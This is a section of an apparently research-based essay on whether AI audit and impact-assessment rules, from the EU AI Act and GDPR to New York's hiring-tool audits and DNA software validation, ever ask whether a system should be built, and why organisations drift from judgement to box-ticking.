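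The test has a gap because the city itself describes the system's purpose. Random checks are a real alternative if the city writes "detecting errors and fraud in applications", but scoring everyone becomes necessary almost by definition if it writes "ranking all applications by their risk of fraud". Other parts of the GDPR limit the city's choice, since the purpose must be legitimate and a public authority generally needs a legal basis that is itself proportionate to a legitimate aim. But the official who writes the assessment often works for the department that wants the system.

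The organisation must consult the data protection authority only if it concludes that a high risk would remain after its safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing.

Under the Digital Omnibus, deployers may now copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them, and the EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template that allows this. A city could therefore include its analysis of necessity in the fundamental rights assessment, which doesn't otherwise require one, or it could copy only the sections that match the six headings.

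### Rules for governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each country that joins to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments must therefore consider whether some uses should exist at all, but they decide which uses are incompatible, and the article doesn't oblige them to ban any. It also applies to whole categories of use, so it wouldn't require anyone to examine one city's software.

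Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official accepts the risk. An agency that doesn't follow the minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

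The previous memorandum, from March 2024, required agencies not to use an AI system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, and to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Under the 2025 rules, an official can still refuse to accept a risk, so the question of whether to use a system at all remains, but the duty to stop now depends mainly on whether the agency has carried out the required practices.

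Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, relies on a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Officials complete it before a system goes into production and publish the results. Some of the questions are about whether to have the system, and officials must give their reasons for automating, say whether they considered a non-automated alternative, and describe what would happen if they did not deploy it.

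The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. A low score brings few obligations, while a high one brings more outside review, more human involvement and fuller explanations to the people affected. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15%. No score means "do not build", but officials or ministers can still refuse a system at the top two levels. The head of the department must approve a third-level system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, decides on fourth-level systems. By then, though, the department may have finished building the system.

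The Dutch assessment of fundamental rights and algorithms, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, begins with the question "why". The first of its four parts covers the problem the agency wants to solve, the aims of the algorithm, the public values involved and the legal basis. The second covers data and technical design, and the third covers how staff will use the output. In the last part, the team identifies which fundamental rights the system would affect and how seriously, then considers whether the system would achieve its aim, whether a less harmful method exists, and whether the aim justifies the harm.

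A welfare department that answered all these questions in order would have discussed nearly every item on the city's list before choosing a model. The instrument is meant to help a group that includes lawyers, technical staff and the officials who commissioned the project discuss it and reach a decision. Its weakness is that it does not legally compel an agency to stop when the answers are poor.

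### Voluntary frameworks and standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary, but it addresses whether a system should be built more plainly than most laws do. An organisation starts by mapping the system's context, purpose, likely benefits and possible harms. According to NIST, it should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. After measuring the risks, the organisation decides again whether the system's "development or deployment should proceed". NIST also advises considering workable alternatives without AI, and safely halting development and deployment where the risks are unacceptable.

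The framework thus provides for one decision early on and another once there are test results. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company can follow every step and still approve a system that most outsiders would reject.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, matters more to auditors because they can certify against it. It requires policies, risk assessments, impact assessments and a set of controls. The accompanying guidance recommends recording why the organisation wants to develop a system, and gives a business case, a customer request and government policy as examples of reasons. Any of these is enough, and an auditor can confirm that the reason is on file without considering whether it is a good one. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and is not an assessment of any particular product.

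ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 impact assessment standard, leaves more room for deciding not to build. It recommends that organisations define sensitive and restricted uses in advance and have a process for approving the finished assessment. A company could use this to keep a list of things it won't build. But this standard is guidance, and the company would write the list itself.

### From technical toolkits to the Situate AI Guidebook

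Many engineers never read a standard and meet AI ethics through a toolkit, such as a software package, worksheet, checklist or deck of cards. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined what the makers of these toolkits think ethical work consists of. In May and June 2021 they searched research papers and, as a practitioner might, Google, and found 57 candidates. They excluded 30, for instance because the toolkit was for classrooms or few people seemed to use it. Each researcher closely read a third of the remaining 27, 16 of which technology companies had helped to produce. They noted each toolkit's description of values, its intended users, the work it required and its assumptions about the workplace, then grouped their examples into themes.

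Wong and colleagues found that toolkits mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. Many toolkit makers called fairness a social as well as a technical problem and recommended involving the people affected, but gave little guidance on how to do so. One tool rates a model as fair if it passes all of the tool's fairness metrics. Wong and colleagues call the underlying attitude solutionism, the belief that the right tool or process can solve an ethical problem.

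The toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied also show who could have said no to a project. In a set of cards from the design company IDEO, any team member may raise a "Pause flag" if a concept doesn't feel human-centred. A guide from the company integrate.ai leaves stalemates to executives and lists business goals among the things that should guide technical choices. Only one toolkit offered resources to help workers organise, which might give an engineer's objection some weight. Wong and colleagues warn that practitioners may stop seeing problems outside a toolkit's scope as legitimate ethical issues. That would be displacement, but they inferred the danger from documents rather than observing it in a workplace. They also chose their sample for variety, so it can't show what share of all toolkits had a given feature. The study is a useful picture of 2021, though much of the field has changed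 since.

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) addressed whether a public agency should build an AI system at all. They found that most existing toolkits start from the assumption that someone has already decided to build the system. In their view, many failures of public-sector AI begin earlier, when an agency chooses a problem and decides to solve it with AI. They designed the guidebook with agency leaders, AI developers and frontline workers from four US public agencies, and with members of three community advocacy groups.

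The guidebook is a set of questions for a group to discuss before development begins, so that it can decide whether to go ahead and under what conditions. The questions cover the goals and intended use of the proposed system, the social and legal issues, the limits of the data and the model, and whether the agency could govern the system properly. Frontline workers take part because they may know, for example, that a shortage of interpreters is delaying cases and that a risk score wouldn't help. This meets the requirement that somebody ask early enough whether to build, but the group has the authority to refuse only if the agency's leaders agree to be bound by the discussion.

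Some government guidance from 2025 contains a version of the same question. The UK government's *AI Playbook* tells civil servants to choose the right tool for the job and accept that AI will sometimes not be the best one. Australia's impact assessment tool for federal agencies has a section on alternatives without AI. These questions are narrower than the council's, since an official can show that AI is the best way to rank welfare applicants without considering whether to rank them. Still, the finding about older toolkits no longer describes all official guidance. Both documents are for governments, so they are poor evidence of what commercial developers use.

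### How far the absence claim holds

The table sets out where each instrument stands. "Binds" means that someone has a legal duty to obey a refusal.

| Instrument | Where the threshold question appears | Who answers | When | Does "no" bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 bans | In the list of banned practices | EU legislators | In advance, for whole categories | Yes, for sale and use |
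| AI Act, Article 5, live facial recognition by police | Necessity and proportionality of each use | A judge or independent authority | Before use, except in emergencies | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Indirectly, since the remaining risk must be acceptable | The provider | Throughout the system's life | Yes, but the provider judges |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Nowhere | Nobody (the deployer writes the assessment) | Before first use | No |
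| AI Act, Article 43 | Nowhere | Nobody (usually the provider does the check) | Before sale | Only failing the requirements blocks sale |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Necessity and proportionality | The organisation, and the regulator if high risk remains | Before using the data | Yes, if the regulator prohibits it |
| Council of Europe treaty, Article 16 | Need for a moratorium or ban | National governments | No fixed stage | Only the duty to consider one |
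| US memorandum M-25-21 | Expected benefit and acceptance of risk | The agency | Before use | Yes, for missing practices, unless waived |
| Canadian directive | Reasons for automating, alternatives, final approval | The department, or ministers at the highest level | Before production | Yes, at the top two levels |
| Dutch assessment | The opening "why" and the final test of rights | The agency's team | Before development | No |
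| NIST framework | Go/no-go decisions | The organisation | Before design and again after testing | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Guidance on recording the reason | The organisation | When setting requirements | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Restricted uses and approval | The organisation | Throughout the system's life | No |
| Situate AI Guidebook | In the whole discussion | Agency staff and others they invite | Before development | No |

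The claim that AI governance leaves out the question of whether to build is false for the field as a whole. It is true of the conformity assessment and the fundamental rights assessment, which are central to the AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems, and it was true of most toolkits until recently. Critics who had mainly those in mind were right about them, but would be wrong to extend the claim to data protection law, the Dutch assessment or NIST's framework, all of which predate the AI Act's adoption.

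Still, few of these instruments require someone outside the project to review a particular system before it is built, with the power to stop it. The strongest prohibitions, in Article 5, cover categories chosen in advance. Where the rules require a decision about an individual system, the organisation that wants the system usually makes it, and outsiders tend to get involved late or only when that organisation reports a serious remaining risk. Commercial developers have the most freedom. A company may never have to justify a product to anyone if the product is outside the banned categories and uses little personal data.

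Defenders of auditing could reply that the table already includes several ways of deciding whether a system should exist, so auditors needn't repeat that work. That is a fair answer for nudifiers and police facial recognition, but a weaker one for the city's welfare software, where the elected council is the obvious body to decide. None of these instruments requires the council to vote on whether to have the system. Officials could complete the data protection assessment and the fundamental rights assessment, notify the market surveillance authority and start scoring applicants without the council ever discussing it.

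## What happens when audit and assessment rules are in force

Where audit and assessment rules are in force, there are few recorded decisions to withdraw a system or not to build one. One employer stopped using hiring software for its New York City jobs, two French high schools never got the facial recognition gates their region had planned, and US federal judges have refused to admit some DNA results. Much of the evidence comes from New York, which has required audits of commercial hiring software for more than three years.

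### What New York's bias audits measure

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). It covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for bias by race and sex, and the employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

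The main number in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group.

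The ratio only compares groups, so software that chose applicants by tossing a coin would get a ratio close to 1. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, whether an interview would work better, or whether the employer needs the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found a few audits that had filled the gap with scores from a random number generator.

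The impact ratio can mislead even as a measure of fairness. Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the interview rate is 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of about 0.33.

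Missing data make things worse. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the first example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 / 150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

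A bad result also has no consequences under Local Law 144. The law requires an employer to stop using a tool that has had no audit in the past year, but not one that did badly in its audit. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The law let all of those employers keep using their tools, although an applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

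### How employers responded

Wright and colleagues studied compliance in the law's first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

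The researchers could not tell whether this was mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether this applies to them. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. A company without a published audit might be breaking the law, have decided that its tool was exempt, or not use such tools at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

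Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio on a public website could help someone suing them for discrimination. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, and possibly most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit that showed two low ratios. It did not reply to the researchers' questions, so it is unclear whether it stopped using the tool or only stopped publishing.

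One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen to stop using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers pause, find out what their tools do and discuss "whether their AEDTs [automated employment decision tools] are even necessary". If they are right, a narrow audit requirement can prompt people to ask whether they should use a system at all, rather than crowding out that question.

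The example is weaker than it appears, though. An employer that had concluded its software was useless or unfair would presumably have dropped it everywhere. Keeping it for jobs outside the city suggests the employer wanted to avoid the audit. New York applicants are still spared the software, but any new paperwork or tax on hiring tools might have had the same effect.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. One possible reason is that complaints weren't reaching the department. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% never got through to the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*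 (2026).

The Comptroller's December 2025 report on the law's first two years called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

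In August 2026, lawyers including Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still citing these gaps as a current issue, but the department has since become more formidable. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, describes a new research division, more money and staff, and a commissioner with a background in aggressive federal enforcement. It counts algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

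Defenders of auditing can fairly say that we can learn little about what audits can do from a law nobody enforced. Better enforcement would fix many of the problems that Wright, Gerchick and the Comptroller found, including missing reports and sloppy calculations. But even if every employer in the city complied perfectly with Local Law 144, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 or one no better than a coin toss could stay in use. Stricter enforcement might still reduce the number of tools, because an employer that expects an inspection has more reason to consider whether its software is worth the trouble.

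Some auditors also want to do more than the law requires. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024) draw on their own work under Local Law 144 to argue that purely mathematical measures of bias can't capture its effects or prevent discrimination. But Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer who doesn't want a thorough audit can therefore hire an auditor who does the minimum.

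### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. Gerchick and colleagues found several claims about Local Law 144 audits that fit the first part of this definition, the use of a weak or narrow audit to lend credibility. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and came with a dashboard showing every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

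The audits contain too little information to judge whether the tools themselves were inadequate. There is also little evidence about whether anyone believed the claims. Some news coverage in 2023 said the law required companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never done. This modestly supports the legitimation claim, that passing a test makes a doubtful system look approved. Better support comes from criminal courts, where a judge must say publicly how much weight a passed test carries.

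### DNA software that meets its standard

When an item such as a gun carries a mixture of several people's DNA, crime laboratories often use probabilistic genotyping software to work out whether a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture as if the suspect did not. STRmix, one of the two leading products, is used by 91 US laboratories, according to its makers.

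Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to run a validation study to find out how well it works in that laboratory. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these studies as audits and compares them with ASB 018, a standard that a US forensic science body published in 2020. Under this standard, a validation is meant to identify the kinds of sample on which the software is reliable enough to use. The software may do well with two people's DNA but badly with five people's, or badly when some of them are related. A laboratory that finds such a limit should refuse to use the software beyond it, though this is a smaller decision than whether to have the software at all.

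Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a public repository, all of them for STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement as generously as they could, and looked for a passage in each report that might satisfy it. All five reports could be read as compliant. They then compared the reports with what the standard is meant to achieve, and here all five fell short:

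- No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. Some did agree to report weak likelihood ratios as inconclusive, but that doesn't stop a strong and wrong result from reaching a jury.
- No laboratory called any error unacceptable. One New York report described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly matched up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample and missed up to 16% of those who had. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, without having said beforehand what it expected.
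- Two laboratories told the software how many people's DNA was in each test sample. In real cases an analyst has to estimate this, and in one of the New York studies analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples.
- Some reports said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratories hadn't tested whether analysts could.

Much of the fault is in how the standard is written. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and a laboratory can do both with very little testing. It mentions limits repeatedly but never requires anyone to set them. The standard was evidently meant to get laboratories to decide where the software should not be used, but that decision is missing from its list of requirements, which is what anyone checking compliance will look at.

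The study covers only five of the hundred or so reports that probably exist, and laboratories that publish their reports may differ from those that don't. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance with it. Jin and colleagues deliberately looked for the least a laboratory could do and still pass, so a strict assessor might fail reports that they passed.

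Judges have cited validation both to admit and to exclude software results. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those of the body that issued ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. If compliance requires as little as Jin and colleagues think, this ruling is an example of the legitimation problem. But in *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, judges excluded results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratories had validated. In *United States v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds. The judges could exclude results because a laboratory had tested the software and the limits of its testing were known. An audit that sets limits gives outsiders who have the power to refuse a basis for doing so, and the five reports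 would give a judge much less to use.

An audit can also help end a whole programme. In April 2019 the Los Angeles police dropped LASER, which scored people on how likely they were to commit violent crimes, a month after the department's inspector general reported that officers were applying its criteria inconsistently. The company Epic kept offering its sepsis tool after the outside study, but revised it and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In both cases the reviewers were free to examine whether the tool worked, and their findings became public.

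### Impact assessments and inventories

The necessity test in data protection law has produced some clear refusals. In 2019 the region around Marseille and Nice planned to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools. It sent its impact assessment to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which found the plan neither necessary nor proportionate because staff could check badges instead. A court annulled the region's decision the following year. This is close to an ideal case for defenders of assessment, because the rules required someone to compare the system with a simpler alternative, and that comparison led to the system being stopped before any pupil used it.

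Companies have lost on the same ground. In February 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, again because there were less intrusive methods, such as ID cards. In both cases an outside regulator overruled an organisation that had been content with its own plan. The two cases show that the necessity test can stop a system, but not how often it does. Organisations don't generally have to publish their data protection assessments, so a project that a company's own privacy officer rejected usually leaves no public trace.

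Canada publishes its algorithmic impact assessments, but they are poor evidence of how often projects are refused. A federal department has to release the results before a system goes into production, so a project it drops halfway through the questionnaire may never appear. Because the published assessments come mostly from projects that went ahead, the public record might show almost no refusals even if the questionnaire had stopped dozens of bad projects.

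US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the one for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Agencies could mark a use as retired but didn't have to explain why, so a system that failed a risk review looks the same as one whose contract ran out. The number of retired systems is therefore not a count of refusals. Even a count of systems that agencies shut down for missing the required practices would not measure refusals, because an agency can finish the paperwork and start again. Waivers are easier to interpret, since each one records a decision to keep using a high-impact system without a safeguard that the rules otherwise require.

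New York City's government keeps a similar list of its own tools. State auditors who examined the city's AI governance in 2026 criticised its reliance on agencies to report what they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list, from March, contained a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting it more fully, but the count doesn't show which tools they decided against.

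### Projects that nobody proposed

The most important effect of these rules may be on projects that never reach an assessment. Suppose a city's departments would normally propose 20 AI systems a year, five of which ought to be refused. The city introduces a strict assessment. Staff realise that those five would fail and don't propose them, and the assessors approve the other 15. The record shows 15 assessments and no refusals, just as it would if the assessors approved everything they were given. It would also look the same if the five missing projects were good ones that nobody had time to do the forms for.

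Existing audits won't show which of these is happening, because outsiders see so few of them. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that even external auditors don't always have to publish. Comparing places would be more informative. Many employers hire both in New York City and elsewhere, so researchers could check whether they cut back on automated tools for their city jobs after July 2023 and kept them for the rest, as one employer said it had. The researchers would need to know which tools each company was using before the law took effect, but the city never collected that information.

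## Why organisations move from judging to checking

Few organisations set out to stop discussing whether a system should exist. If they discuss it less anyway, the likely causes are what employers reward and what their staff have the power to do. Two older theories, one from accounting and one from employment law, describe how checking can gradually replace judgement without anyone intending it. AI adds its own pressures. Interviews with people who build, buy and review AI systems provide much stronger evidence for some of these pressures than for others.

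### Organisations that make themselves easy to audit

The British accounting scholar Michael Power set out the first theory in *The Audit Society* (1997), after British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Applied to a hospital, the steps are roughly these:

1. The public wants assurance about something hard to observe, such as whether the hospital treats patients well.
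2. An auditor can't judge thousands of treatments, so the auditor checks whether the hospital has a system for controlling quality, with written aims, records and reviews.
3. The hospital expands that system, because it needs something to show the auditor.
4. Managers start to run the hospital through the system. A clean audit then shows that the system is in order, and people take this to mean that patients get good care.

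The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate closely fits this description, because a city with an excellent risk register could earn one regardless of what its residents think about scoring welfare applicants.

Power distinguished two ways in which organisations respond to audits. In decoupling, they set up a department to deal with auditors and carry on as before everywhere else. In colonisation, the staff adopt the auditors' idea of good work. Only colonisation would displace the threshold question. If a compliance office fills in forms while the council argues about the software as it always would have, the city has wasted some money, but the council is still free to ask whether it should have the software. Under colonisation, if a resident asked why the city has the software, officials would reply that it passed its assessment.

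### Paperwork that courts accept as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the second theory from employment discrimination law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating but left the meaning of discrimination vague. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers, whose jobs grew with this work, advised employers that such structures would protect them from lawsuits. Once most large employers had them, judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked, so employers helped to define the law they were supposed to obey. Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to these structures in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999.

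This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation sets up structures that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct the rule was aimed at. Edelman thought these structures could sometimes have a real effect, since an equal opportunity office with a determined head could change how a company hired. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later applied the theory to privacy laws, which also contain vague duties. Waldman argued that compliance staff and the sellers of compliance software had turned these duties into policies, training sessions and completed assessments, which companies could present as proof of obedience whether or not they protected anyone's data.

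Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) suspect in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that the same thing is starting to happen with AI. They reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found firms setting up committees, compulsory checklists and internal audits. The early steps of Edelman's theory are therefore in place, since the duties are vague and a growing profession interprets them. The last step, in which courts defer to the paperwork, hasn't happened. No court has had to decide whether a provider's paperwork satisfies the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, because those duties don't apply yet. Authorities don't always defer, either. The French data protection regulator read the impact assessment for facial recognition at two high schools and still rejected the plan.

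### Rules written for toys and medical devices

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) notes that the AI Act relies partly on the same legal framework as EU rules for toys and medical devices. Under product safety law, a manufacturer has to show that a toy won't choke a child, but not that the toy is needed. That is sensible for toys, because officials who had to approve the need for each one would be slow and often wrong. Parents can also choose not to buy a toy, whereas welfare applicants can't opt out of the city's software.

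Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the product model also puts most of the duties on the provider. Their example is people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too much. The provider must design a high-risk system so that its human overseers can stay aware of this tendency, but part of the cause lies within the organisation that uses the system, and the provider doesn't run that organisation. The same mismatch affects the threshold question of whether to build the system at all. A vendor that sells one fraud model to forty cities knows the model well, but it is badly placed to judge whether any of those cities needs it and has a commercial interest in concluding that they all do.

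The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what that is. European standards bodies are supposed to fill such gaps, but they tend to avoid value judgements. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people use such an app and 20 of them have melanoma. An app that told everyone they were healthy would be right 9,980 times, which is 99.8%, and would miss every cancer. A second app that found 18 of the 20 cancers and raised 500 false alarms would be right 9,498 times, or about 95%. Almost anyone would prefer the second app, but deciding how many false alarms are worth one detected cancer is a value judgement.

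Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy to tell providers how to select, measure and document their metrics, but to leave the hard choices to the providers, with enforcement agencies reviewing those choices later. They expect this because standards bodies usually avoid difficult normative questions, the uses of AI vary enormously, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that standards will settle all the value questions that the Act leaves open, such as how much unequal treatment is too much. Meding adds that some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so a developer can choose the one that makes a system look fair.

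This restraint is easy to defend, because nobody elected the members of standards committees, and few people would want them to decide how many missed cancers are tolerable, let alone whether cities may score the poor. But then no one is clearly responsible for deciding how many errors are tolerable. Legislators leave that question to the standards bodies, which leave it to the provider, where an engineer may settle it by setting a threshold. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) cites research which found that automation had moved discretion in public decisions from officials to developers. An engineer can decide how many honest applicants the software will flag without anyone having decided that the city should flag applicants. This is strong evidence that the rules on high-risk systems omit the question of whether a system should exist,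 but not that compliance checks displaced it, because EU legislators never gave anyone the job of asking it about a particular high-risk system.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies commonly choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this incentive on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories hired their own auditors, as was normal, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then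 polluted less.

No one has run a comparable experiment on AI audits. Deng and colleagues argue that evaluators commissioned by AI companies are not truly independent, because the company decides which assessments take place and on what terms. New York's law on hiring software has the same weakness, since employers pick their own auditors.

Payment also affects what the auditor examines. The client sets the terms of the job, and a software vendor has little reason to pay somebody to ask whether its product should exist. But changing who pays would not be enough to make auditors ask that question. The independent auditors in Gujarat measured pollution more honestly and still had no reason to ask whether the factory should be there.

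### What companies reward

More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than developing and releasing products. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the studies used, with an average of 27 participants. The complaint appears in both early and recent studies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners about which company structures helped or hindered their work. Deng and colleagues count Rakova among the early researchers who found that the pursuit of profit and speed left responsible AI work short of resources. Ali and colleagues (2023) studied employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that the priority given to product launches was a barrier, and that ethics was hard to quantify in companies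 that rewarded people for hitting metrics. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) repeats the finding about launches.

Newer studies report much the same. The AI practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described professional cultures that put speed and measurable performance ahead of sustained ethical reflection. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combines interviews with a survey of product managers. One interviewee said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff", and found it frightening that colleagues were releasing AI products that nobody could audit or track. This manager saw too little checking and no clear way to proceed once somebody had blocked a release.

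These rewards favour measurable criteria over contested ones. An engineer can finish a fairness test within a week and report a number, whereas an argument about whether the product should exist may never end and will probably annoy the people who decide on promotions. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, according to Deng and colleagues. This gives employees a reason to do a neglected job, but it rewards them for documenting a project, not for questioning it. People can also use numbers to end an argument without resolving it. One 2023 study in the review found practitioners running every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picking some to justify the model.

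Responsible-AI staff rarely have the authority to stop a project themselves. Deng and colleagues discuss a proposal for algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. They report that such boards remain relatively rare and often have unclear authority, few resources or little connection to product development. Senior managers frequently resist employees' requests for work that would cost money or delay a launch.

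Competition probably makes this worse, though the evidence is thin. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that rivalry shortens the time for review and weakens ethics staff even where the formal structures survive. The study relies on public documents and includes no company free of competition, so it can't separate the effects of rivalry from those of ordinary management failure. The studies of startups in Deng and colleagues' review provide somewhat better support. They found that the struggle to survive left startups even less room for this work than large companies had.

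Practitioners in several of these studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. According to Deng and colleagues, they blamed a shortage of time, money and staff. On that account, filling in forms was all people could still manage because companies had not funded careful thought, not because the forms had displaced it.

The review is limited evidence. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, all nine have published studies of the kind it reviews, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. More importantly, the work these studies found companies neglecting is mostly fairness testing, explanation and documentation, and a company could fund all of that generously without ever discussing whether to build the product.

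### How public agencies decide

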